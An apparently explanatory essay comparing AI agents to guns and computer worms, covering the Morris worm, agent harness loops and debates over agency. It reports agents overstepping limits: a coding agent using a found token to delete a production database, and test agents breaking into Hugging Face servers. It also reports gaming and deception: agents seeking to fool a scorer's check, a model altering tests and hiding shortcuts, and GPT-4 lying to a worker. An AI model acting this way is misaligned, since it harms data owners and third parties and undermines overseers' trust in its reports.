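# AI Agents Compared to Guns and to Computer Worms

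## What the two comparisons say about an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and issuing more commands, with little or no human help. Writers who disagree about how dangerous agents are have compared them to guns and to computer worms. A gun does nothing until a person loads it, aims it and pulls the trigger, whereas a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine and keeps going after its author releases it. People who think of an agent as a gun will look for the person who used it and want rules about who may use one, while those who think of it as a worm will worry about how to stop a program that no one is controlling.

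### Models, harnesses and tool calls

Such an agent is built around a language model, a trained program that takes text and returns probable next pieces of text. Given a request for a command that lists the files in a folder, the model returns the text of such a command but cannot run it. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, prompts the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results.

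Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of two hundred files by sorting them into years and removing duplicates. The harness first sends the model a text containing the user's request, a description of the available tools (list a folder, move a file, delete a file) and the format for requesting one. The model returns a line in that format, naming the listing tool and the folder. This line is a tool call, which is model output that the harness executes as an instruction. The harness runs the listing, adds the two hundred file names to the text and sends the longer text back. The next output may be a call to create a folder named "2024", and the one after that a call to move an invoice into it. The loop continues until an output contains no tool call or the harness reaches its step limit. The AI agent is the whole arrangement of language model, harness, tools and permissions, running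 in a loop towards a goal.

The request in this example does not define a duplicate, so the user has not fully decided which files to delete. If the folder holds one file called "budget" and another called "budget final", the model's output determines whether the harness deletes "budget". A harness can ask the user to confirm each deletion, but Zdziarski (2026), in *AI Can't Kill Us All Without a Few Idiots*, complains of "click fatigue", where people start to ignore such requests or bypass them altogether.

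A chatbot also contains a language model, and differs from an agent in its degree of autonomy. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* contrasts chatbots, which need a person to prompt them at every turn, with agents that operate other applications on somebody's behalf. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, told the magazine that an agent must be able to adapt. An agent booking a holiday, for example, should try another airline if the best flight is full. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, describe agents as AI systems that actively pursue goals, and add that the concept is not new. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American that his field has for decades regarded all its systems as agents, some of them very simple. The arguments about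 guns and worms mostly concern the newer kind, which contains a language model.

### Worms, viruses and the Morris worm

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help at each step. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford defines a worm more technically as a program that can run independently and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and cannot run until that program runs, so in practice somebody usually has to open the infected file. The press called all of these harmful programs viruses, but Spafford puts ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in May 2000, closer to a Trojan horse than to a worm because recipients had to run it themselves.

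Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built early computer worms in the late 1970s to do useful work across a network, not as weapons. They took the name from the "tapeworms" in a 1975 novel by John Brunner. A case a decade later gave the word its present meaning.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, began writing a worm in October 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's federal appeals ruling, he wanted to demonstrate how weak security was on the networks of the day. Spafford, who fought the worm at Purdue University, is less sure, because Morris never explained his motive in public and nobody can infer it from the code. The worm contained nothing designed to destroy data. It also had no way to stop its own spread, and starting it required a complicated string of arguments, so Spafford thinks an accidental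 release unlikely.

The worm had four ways into a machine: a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, a feature that let trusted machines log in without a password, and password guessing. Once inside, it collected the addresses of other machines and tried those. Morris wanted it to stay unnoticed, so he designed each arriving copy to check whether the machine already had one and, if so, not to install itself. But administrators could have exploited that check by making their machines falsely answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. Machines received the query far more often than he had estimated, and copies piled up until the computers had no capacity left for anything else. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine, normally below 10 on the standard measure, rose to 100.

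Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide its origin at Cornell. Nobody counted the infections exactly, but Spafford gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the about 60,000 then on the internet. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000. After Morris saw what was happening, a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analysed the worm and circulated fixes. Most sites were clean after two days, with no apparent permanent damage, though dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. Infection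 attempts by stray copies continued into early December.

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to enter the computers. The Second Circuit held that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the entry, so it did not matter that the worm had done more than he wanted.

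The worm's other legacy was the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced on 13 December 1988. Its purpose was to put experts, affected users and government authorities in touch during an attack. Accounts differ on what prompted it. Spafford credits a separate break-in on 29 November, coming so soon after the worm. *Computer Security*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the team to 14 November, after a memo by two DARPA computer scientists. That was before the break-in, so the worm alone would have been reason enough. DARPA's own announcement mentions only the worm. About 300 such teams later formed around the world.

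Orman (2003) wrote in *The Morris Worm* that the event was either computer vandalism or "the Internet's first mobile agent experiment". Orman was joking about an older kind of agent, but the joke anticipates the comparison of AI agents to computer worms.

### The parts of each comparison

Each comparison has several parts, and an agent has a counterpart for most of them.

| Comparison | Part | Nearest counterpart in an AI agent |
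|---|---|---|
| Gun | Maker | The company that trained the model, and whoever wrote the harness |
| Gun | Owner | The person or firm that runs the agent and grants its permissions |
| Gun | Shooter | The person who sets the task |
| Gun | Trigger | The request that starts the loop, or a timer or incoming message |
| Gun | Aim | The wording of the task, then the model's output at each step |
| Gun | Ammunition | Tools, passwords and permissions |
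| Worm | Author | The developers of model and harness, and the writer of the task |
| Worm | Release | Starting the loop with access to outside systems |
| Worm | Host | The machine running the harness, and the servers running the model |
| Worm | Payload | The task, or whatever harm the agent does on a machine |
| Worm | Copying | Nothing, in the folder example |
| Worm | Clean-up | Ending the loop, cancelling passwords, undoing the changes |

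The comparison to a gun works well for ammunition, because an agent that tidies folders cannot delete files without a deletion tool, much as an unloaded gun cannot fire. It works badly for the trigger and the aim. The user makes one request, and the harness may then execute three hundred tool calls. The user also chooses the folder but not the files, so part of the aiming happens after the trigger is pulled, in text that possibly no one has read.

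The worm comparison is also inaccurate in places. Morris wrote every rule in advance, including the one-in-seven rule, and was surprised only by their combined effect, whereas nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance. A worm also carries everything it needs to each new host, while the folder agent usually depends on a model running on its developer's servers, and the developer can cut off the account. Agents that use open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and run the model's parameters, and its developer cannot recall them.

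The largest difference between a worm and most AI agents is that a worm copies itself. An agent that tidies folders does not. To spread, it would have to install its harness on another machine and either bring a model along or find one there. Alternatively, it could plant text that other agents read and follow as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. Researchers have built AI-driven worms to test such possibilities, so the difference does not hold for every agent.

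### Who has compared AI with guns

Axios compared AI to guns in December 2023, about a year before companies began to market agents widely. *AI's colossal puppet show* urges people to stop writing that "AI did this", arguing that a program has only the goals people give it. It adapts the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" to argue that AI does not tell lies, people use AI to tell them. In American politics, people usually use the slogan to oppose restrictions on guns, but Axios used it to argue that talk of independent machines lets the people who design and direct them escape responsibility, and that society has a legitimate interest in limiting the harm. Axios acknowledged one difference from guns, that people tend to see AI as autonomous, but treated this as a habit of human perception.

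The examples in the Axios article are fake pictures and election misinformation, which a person asks for and then spreads. The folder agent is a harder case because its work also begins with a human instruction, but that instruction doesn't specify which files to remove.

In January 2025, Fortune published *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* (Lazzaro, 2025), which discussed a man who had used ChatGPT while planning to blow up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and people who had used a video tool to insert cartoon characters into footage of mass shootings. Lazzaro called the dispute over blame "the same conversation America has long been having about guns", but argued that users are not solely to blame, because making a harmful thing easy contributes to it. Lazzaro also quoted Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, who said that researchers cannot predict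 what these systems will produce, a difficulty that gun makers do not have.

People who explicitly compared AI to guns in 2026 drew different conclusions. In April the blog post *Is ChatGPT an Accomplice to Murder?* (2026) turned the slogan into a question, after the gunman at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. On 31 July *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026) began from a different slogan, that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued against the hasty spread of powerful models and favoured cautious deployment that lets defenders keep pace with attackers. A day later *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere* (Knighton, 2026), on a gun-rights site, used the analogy to argue for widespread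 access. The comparison evidently does not commit anyone to a policy, since people bring to it what they already think about guns.

*AI Agents Let You Automate the Shooting* (Huffman, 2026) applies the image of shooting yourself in the foot to AI agents. The title comes from a joke ChatGPT made in a conversation about programming languages that make such accidents easy. Huffman, a software engineer, had just finished a course and come away with the impression that there are a great many ways to subvert an AI system. In the joke, the user is the victim of an accident and the agent does the shooting, the one act that the usual gun comparison reserves for a person.

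Other writers reason the same way without comparing AI to a gun. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to kill than of AI itself. One of Franzen's reasons, though, does not apply to guns: an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, explains agents through office macros, recorded operations that a user replays with one keystroke. An essay from the Oxford Internet Institute treats AI as a tool and attributes agency only to the human user. Zdziarski uses the image of a child with a sharp knife and blames the adult who handed it over. The child is closer to an agent than a gun is, because the child does something the adult did not choose. Several of these writers rely on the execution argument, that a model cannot act because its output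 has no effect until a person or program executes it.

### Five questions

Neither comparison fits completely, so it is more useful to ask the same five questions about the gun, the worm and the agent.

1. What starts it? A finger starts a gun. Morris started the worm once, and after that each copy started the next. A person's request can start an agent, but so can a timer or an email.
2. What chooses its actions? The shooter chooses the target, and Morris chose the worm's rules. With an agent the person sets a goal and the model's output supplies the steps.
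3. Does it spread? A gun does not, and a worm does by definition. For an agent the answer depends on its tools, its permissions and the defences of the machines it can reach.
4. Who answers for the harm? Morris did, for damage the court did not require him to have intended. With guns, the maker's share of liability is a separate dispute from the shooter's guilt. An agent may have a model developer, a harness developer, an owner and a user, all different.
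5. What stops it? A shooter can stop firing. Morris could not call the worm back, and the instructions for killing it arrived too late. Somebody can end an agent's loop by shutting down the harness, provided they know that it is running and can reach the machine.

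## Why a model's output does nothing until something executes it

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into servers at Hugging Face, another AI company, and press reports described agents that had gone rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport objected that a language model on its own cannot break into anything, since all it does is produce likely next pieces of text. This is the execution argument. Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?*, set out most of it that month, and *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), from the end of August, supplied the rest. Put in order, it has four premises:

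1. A language model receives text and returns text, and does nothing else.
2. Text changes nothing on a computer until a program or a person acts on it.
3. In an agent, that program is the harness. People write it, give it tools and decide how long it runs unsupervised.
4. The plans in a model's output are unpredictable, but not malicious. Newport calls malicious intent "a nonsensical notion" for a system with a static architecture.

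Newport concludes that nothing went rogue, and that people who connect an unpredictable source of plans to powerful tools and leave it running are at fault for the damage. This conclusion applies only to such systems, and Newport thinks most AI that performs at or above human level is predictable and controllable.

The first three premises describe the software. Stephan Schwab, a consultant, points out in Caimito Agile Life's *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (2026) that a model is a set of numbers in files, which do nothing until a program loads them. Premise 4 is weaker. Fixed parameters can still favour harmful outputs, just as a loaded die favours sixes. So the premise rules out a model that suddenly turns malicious, but not one that came out of training with a harmful tendency. Newport also gives little weight to the scheming that sometimes appears in models' written reasoning,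 citing studies in which models invented plausible reasons unrelated to how they had reached an answer. Those studies are a good reason to doubt that such text is evidence of intent, but they don't explain what produced the plan.

Others put the argument more strongly. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, denies that AI can take independent actions at all. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) describes a hacking agent as a simple program written in the programming language Python. The program sends a chatbot a prompt saying that it is taking part in a hacking contest and asking how to start. The chatbot suggests commands for identifying the target's software. The program runs them, adds the results to its next prompt and requests the next step. In Doctorow's account, the chatbot "isn't really directing the operation" and is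 a front end to a database of earlier contests.

Training on contest transcripts adjusts a model's parameters so that similar text becomes more probable, even in situations that no transcript covers. The model does not contain a searchable archive of the transcripts. If the chatbot is not directing the operation, the Python program is hardly a better candidate, because the same program would run if the task were preparing a tax return.

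### The loop in symbols

Let h(t) be the history at turn t, meaning all the text the harness sends to the model. At the first turn, this is the task and a list of tools. Let w(t) be the state of the machine's files, accounts and connections. Each turn has three steps.

1. The model draws an action from the history: a(t) ~ M(h(t)). M is the model, and the sign ~ means that it assigns probabilities to possible outputs, from which the software picks one, usually with some randomness.
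2. The harness executes the action, which gives a result and may change the machine: E(a(t), w(t)) = (o(t), w(t+1)).
3. The harness extends the history: h(t+1) = h(t) + a(t) + o(t), where + means joining texts end to end.

The three steps repeat until the loop ends.

Ben Recht asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a minimal agent that exposes each step. The result, which Recht describes in Theory of Computing Report's *Secrets of Intelligence Services* (2026), was 400 lines of Python with three tools that let it read a file, write a file and run a command. Recht asked it to create a file containing the words "hello world". The model's first reply contained an instruction to write the file, and its second signaled that the job was finished. The harness sent the whole history again each time, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In longer runs, Newport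 notes, a harness will usually store the results and send a summary instead of the full history.

Now give the folder agent three tools (list a folder, compare two files, delete a file) and ask it to remove duplicates.

| Turn | Model's output a(t) | Result o(t) | Folder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to list the folder | Three names: "budget", "budget final", "invoice" | Unchanged |
| 2 | Call to compare the two budgets | 212 of 214 lines match | Unchanged |
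| 3 | Call to delete "budget" | Deletion succeeded | "budget final" and "invoice" remain |

The history h(4) contains the task, three calls and three results. The model's next output is a report that the folder is tidy, and the loop ends. If the user needed the two lines that differed, the harm happened at turn 3. But the user wrote only h(1), and neither budget appears in it.

Suppose we remove the execution step. The model still returns a call to list the folder, but there is no o(1), and w(2) is the same as w(1). If the harness keeps prompting, the model can only guess at the file names. It might well produce a call to delete "budget", but the file would still be there. The machine changes only through E, which is premise 2 written as algebra.

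Suppose a person replaces E, reading each call and typing the command by hand. If they notice the two differing lines, they can refuse, in which case o(3) records a refusal and the run takes another course. But someone who types whatever appears on the screen ends up with the same folder as before. Doctorow describes following a chatbot's instructions for an hour and finding at step 10 that everything went wrong at step 3. Executing the calls by hand protects the folder only if the person judges them first. Judging is also slow. One reader of Newport objected that having a human approve every request does not scale, and that long-running agents can do things that supervised systems cannot.

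### Davies's office macro

Davies builds the same loop out of ordinary office software. The first version of the macro picks a friend from a list, emails a request for help with writing some other macro, waits for the reply and displays it. This saves few keystrokes. The second version checks whether the reply contains code and, if so, runs it. If the code works, the macro sends a thank-you note; if not, it emails the output back and waits again. Davies then has the macro download and run any code it finds when a reply links to Stack Exchange, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. When a friend runs out of ideas, the macro writes to another one and includes everything tried so far. Davies argues that an AI agent is just this macro with a chatbot in place of the friends.

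Davies concedes that the reader has to suspend disbelief, since no macro could reliably recognise code or understand that a friend has given up. The comparison shows well how reckless it is to run code that nobody has read. But the friends in it are people, and if one of them sent a program that wiped the disk, we would blame the friend for writing it as well as Davies for running it. Since the friends make choices and take the place of the model in an agent, the comparison cannot show that a model makes no choices.

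Davies also has little sympathy for anyone who repeatedly calls an unpredictable function, feeds its output back in and then claims to be surprised. The arithmetic partly supports this view. If each call had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly off course, the chance of at least one such call in 1,000 would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Recht, from whom Davies first got the idea, concludes almost the opposite about the same loop, arguing that feedback makes a model's output more predictable because a precise program tests it at every turn.

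Which of them is right depends on the error. When code fails to run, o(t) contains an error message, and the model can fix the fault in its next output. But if the harness deletes the wrong budget, o(3) still contains a success message, and every later turn builds on a mistake recorded in the history as progress. So calls do not fail independently, and my simple sum is valid only if they do. A long run can also do very well on the things its results measure while drifting in everything else.

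### Loops that start other loops

One of the tools can start another loop. Newport explains that this helps in a long run, when the prompt may become so cluttered that the model loses track, or so long that it no longer fits. The harness prompts the model to describe the next step only in general terms, then starts a second loop, called a sub-agent, to carry it out. The sub-agent begins with a fresh prompt containing only what the step requires, and returns its result when it finishes. It can also start further loops. Newport considers "swarm" a needlessly frightening name for this way of managing prompts.

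Here, a(t) is a call to start a loop with task g. The harness creates a new history containing only g, runs that loop to its end and returns the final output as o(t). This can greatly reduce the amount of text sent to the model. Suppose a job has ten steps with twenty tool calls each, and every call adds one unit of text. A single loop sends 1 unit at the first call and 200 at the last, or 20,100 in total. With sub-agents, the main loop makes ten calls and sends 55 units, and each of the ten smaller loops sends 210, for a total of 2,155.

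The execution argument also applies to sub-agents, since each is another harness loop, but they make the human's role smaller. The harness's author provides the tool for starting loops, but the model's outputs determine when a loop starts and what task it gets, so a user who has typed one sentence may have forty loops running without knowing it.

Newport's explanation did not fit the OpenAI case. Readers pointed out that those agents had been working in parallel on separate tasks, with no main loop above them, and had found a way to communicate. A day after publishing the post, Newport corrected it to say that many hundreds of independent loops had left each other messages. This structure differs from a tree of sub-agents because the output of one loop becomes part of the result that another loop reads through a channel nobody built for the purpose. Every message still needed a harness to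 write it and another to read it, so premises 1 to 3 hold here as well, but we can infer much less from them about who arranged the exchange.

### Who chose to delete the budget?

The execution argument shows that the wiring is necessary for the harm, since no file disappears without E, but not that whoever did the wiring chose the act. The harness's author wrote a program that can delete any file, and the user asked for duplicates to be deleted, but neither of them chose to delete "budget".

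Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, explains that the gap arises because ordinary software receives both a goal and a method, while an agent often receives only the goal. To produce a payroll file with ordinary software, a programmer specifies the query, the validation rules and the format, and if the result is wrong, somebody can find the faulty line. Trent still holds people responsible for what an agent does, arguing that a human created the conditions for it. That may be right, but it is a judgement about carelessness or duty, which doesn't require anybody to have chosen the particular act.

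Newport's own evidence supports this. The OpenAI test used ExploitGym, a collection of 869 hacking exercises, most of which suggest a weakness to exploit. The ExploitGym paper reports that agents frequently exploited a different one. Newport takes this as a sign of how unpredictable models are. In these cases, people also supplied both a goal and a method, and the model's output replaced the method.

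A defender could reply that a model does not choose anything either. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that picking an output at random from a set of probabilities is neither choice nor authorship, and that moral responsibility requires commitments which a model does not have. If that is correct, the model did not choose to delete "budget", but it doesn't follow that the user did. Someone who throws dice to decide which file to delete has chosen to gamble with the files, but the dice determine which one is deleted. The execution argument is persuasive partly because it seems to leave a human as the only one who could have made the decision, when there may be nobody who chose that particular file.

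### Worms need a computer too

A copy of the Morris worm on a disk in a drawer infects no computers, because instructions change nothing until a computer runs them. The worm also depended on other people, who built the computers, left the flaws in the mail program and connected everything to a network. Yet nobody infers from this that the worm did nothing, or that the administrators in Utah attacked their own machine.

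The first three premises therefore apply to worms as well as to agents. If they were enough to make an agent a mere instrument, like a gun, they would also make a worm one, even though worms are the standard example of a program out of control. So the execution argument cannot by itself show that agents are more like guns than like worms.

Its defenders could answer that a worm's author fixes its instructions in advance, as Morris did, so the worm's file already contains its behaviour. No model file contains a plan to delete "budget"; that plan formed only when a harness sent a particular history to a particular model. On this view, a worm can fairly be said to attack, but saying the same of a model is misleading. The difference is real, but it also makes agents less like guns, since a bullet goes where the barrel points. If nobody has settled the steps beforehand, the person who starts an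 agent has less control over what follows than Morris did.

Consent is a better argument for the gun comparison. A worm makes strangers' computers run it, and the Morris worm had four ways of getting in to do so, whereas a harness runs because somebody installed it and gave it permissions. This difference seems to me decisive for the folder agent, which is much more like a gun because its loop can't run without a willing owner. The argument holds only while the agent's effects stay on machines whose owners agreed to them. Caimito Agile Life gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise failed backup jobs. The assistant has a general command tool on a diagnostics machine, which holds credentials for an intermediate computer that can reach a private database server. Each hop relies on software and passwords that people put there, but no person has to decide anything between the first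 hop and the last.

Defenders could instead give up the classification and keep the practical advice, which is to look at the harness because people can inspect and change it. Schwab says a prompt that tells a model to be careful is only guidance, while a tool that cannot delete records is a boundary. I see no good objection to that. It applies equally to worms, since administrators in 1988 stopped one by repairing the flaws in their systems.

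### A loop that keeps running

The execution argument focuses on a single call, in which text goes in, text comes out and nothing else happens. Programmers increasingly use systems that keep calling the model. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, distinguishes the loop inside a coding agent from a second loop around it. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a machine that takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. An outer harness then checks whether the task is finished. If not, it sends another message, starts a fresh session or passes the task to another machine, so work continues after the model's own output would have ended it. Ronacher has had little success with this method for code that matters to him, and finds the results too defensive.

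Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that he no longer prompts Claude and instead writes loops that do. Slashdot's *Forget Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a similar setup from the developer Peter Steinberger, who has OpenAI's coding agent maintain his code, wake every five minutes and hand out work to other threads. In such a setup, something is always running to execute the model's output. The output still does nothing until it is executed, but that is about as reassuring as the fact that a computer does nothing without electricity.

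This makes it reasonable to treat the running loop, for practical purposes, as an actor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, reach a similar view from how models are trained in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow models instead of designing them, so models already do things that neither users nor engineers asked for. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests. Users reported that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the available training methods reward whatever cheating goes undetected, and that training for effectiveness makes models more driven. They write that once a tool can plan its own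 escape, it may be time to stop regarding it as just a tool.

A defender of the execution argument would object that the screwdriver image leaves out the harness, since something had to carry out the plan. But a test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, creates trouble for premise 2. The task required a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model generated a false reply that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. The execution step depended on a person, and the false reply helped to get it done. Text can affect whether somebody executes it, so people don't always settle how a model's output will be executed before the model produces it.

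The supplement's evidence for "initiative" is thinner. Cheating on tests shows that outputs can depart from what people wanted, which Newport grants and calls unpredictability. The two sides disagree about whether the departures have a direction. A reader of Newport's blog defended describing agents as if they had beliefs and goals, which philosophers call the intentional stance, because it yields predictions. For example, if the agents in the OpenAI case had not "believed" that a scorer would check their methods, they would presumably have skipped much of what they did. Researchers could test that prediction by changing the information about the scorer in the agents' history, whereas calling the agents unpredictable doesn't suggest such a test.

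### The dispute over the word "agent"

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "agent" for different parts of the system. Newport and Recht apply the word to the harness, which is why Recht can say the agent contains no machine learning. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks of agents as language models that call tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) locates the agent in its prompt and describes the model as interchangeable in principle. Its definition doesn't require tools, so a chatbot with a system prompt would qualify. It is obvious that an agent has no plans of its own if the word means the harness, but not if it means the whole loop.

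*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) raises the concern that this confusion will reach public opinion and policy. Botti (2025) complains in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for something researchers defined decades ago. In reinforcement learning and robotics, an agent is a system that selects actions in response to inputs from its environment. By that definition, both the folder agent and a thermostat are agents.

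Critics object to the other things the word "agent" implies. In everyday use an agent is someone we can hold responsible, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that companies profit from having both the technical and everyday meanings available. It attributes the appearance of initiative to repeated model calls inside well-established program structures. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports the critics' view that these systems have no goals apart from their prompts. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that agency requires forethought, intentionality and the ability to regulate and reflect on oneself. She disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. These criteria may be right for moral agency, but they are of little help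 in predicting whether a program that calls a model in a loop will delete a file.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that a system counts as an agent only if it is distinguishable from its surroundings, remains the same thing over time and across separate runs, and behaves consistently. Language models have difficulty meeting these conditions because they store nothing between calls, can give different answers to the same question, can change their output after small changes of wording, and encounter the world only as text. Adding a memory doesn't fix this, because the memory is just more text in the prompt. Tools let the text trigger real actions and also leave a useful log, but the same instruction may trigger a different action next time.

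In the symbols above, M never changes and all the continuity is in h(t), a text that the harness can edit, shorten or copy. Anyone with a copy of the history and access to the same model can run a second loop, and it is hard to say which loop is the original, whereas a gun can be identified by its serial number. Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that only function matters, and answer that inconsistency has serious consequences when the stakes are high. That is a reason not to trust agents with important work, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, since a system that nobody can reliably re-identify is also harder to find and shut down.

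*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, separate from intelligence. The three dimensions of agency it describes are how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. The paper proposes measuring and controlling these through the model's internal representations. Such measurements could reveal a model's tendency to persist, but they would miss Steinberger's five-minute timer because it is in the harness.

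## What agents did when nobody had chosen the target

A shooter chooses the target and the moment to fire. A person who runs an agent keeps less of that choice when the model's output controls more of the program. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels on this basis. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The last column of the table applies each level to tidying a folder.

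| Level | What the model's output controls | What people control | Tidying a folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program | Everything | The program prints the model's advice |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path | The output marks a file "keep" or "discard", and fixed code does the rest |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions the program performs | The output names the file to delete |
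| Multi-step agent | Which function runs next, when, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | The folder agent described earlier |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | Nothing | The model writes its own clean-up program and the harness runs it |

Someone using a first-level system has about as much control as a shooter, while the user of the folder agent, which is on the fourth level, has much less. Any agent with a tool for running commands can reach the fifth level, because it can write a script and run it. Even Recht's 400-line program has such a tool. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, an agent is not fully autonomous while it is confined to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching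 outside systems.

The paper argues that risks to people grow as they give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the fifth level of its scale. The scale measures who controls the program but not what the program can affect. An agent whose only tool deletes customer databases is at the fourth level, below an agent that writes code on a computer with no network connection. The scale also doesn't record who chose the target. People can let an agent decide the steps and still choose the target themselves, as they do with a guided missile, so only actual cases can show whether they did.

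### A routine job at PocketOS

Most of the well-documented cases come from hacking tests, but one happened during ordinary work at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which customers were using, and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. By Crane's account, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider.

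People had set the task, left the token where the agent could read it and kept the backups with the data. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so it hardly makes sense to speak of a target. The case is a more damaging version of the lost budget file.

### How Hugging Face became a target

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the collection of hacking exercises that Newport discusses. The agents that caused the trouble ran mostly on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access, but it could install software from a store inside OpenAI's network. For this test, OpenAI left out the filters that block hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability.

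In each exercise, the agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to review about 1,300 transcripts. They found that each agent was told to use one specified weakness in the software and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

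ExploitGym's creators say that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be solved that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages to each other.

Those messages began on 8 July. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had spent hours on an exercise with no solution, and left a request for help in the software store, where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper online, which describes a second check on how an agent obtained its flag. So hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool that check, which OpenAI's version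 did not include.

On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked on the message board whether anyone had a login for Hugging Face. It had noticed a restricted dataset on the company's site with records of another model's attempts at similar exercises. A second agent took up the request and on 10 July found working credentials exposed on the public web. The next day it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and a third agent got the servers to run its commands. Hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join. METR estimates that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

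No person chose Hugging Face as the target, and no single agent clearly did either. One agent was seeking a dataset, another supplied passwords, and the rest followed what was already working. The Morris worm also found its victims without help from Morris, but it used a rule he had written for collecting addresses, whereas OpenAI's staff had written no rule that led to Hugging Face. They did not choose the timing either, since the break-in came more than three days after they started the runs.

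To find out why so many agents joined, the investigators had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that marks the exercises, and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had received an assignment from another agent. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR did not have time to check the sorting closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents were looking for clues at Hugging Face, and breaking into it did nothing to improve any agent's score.

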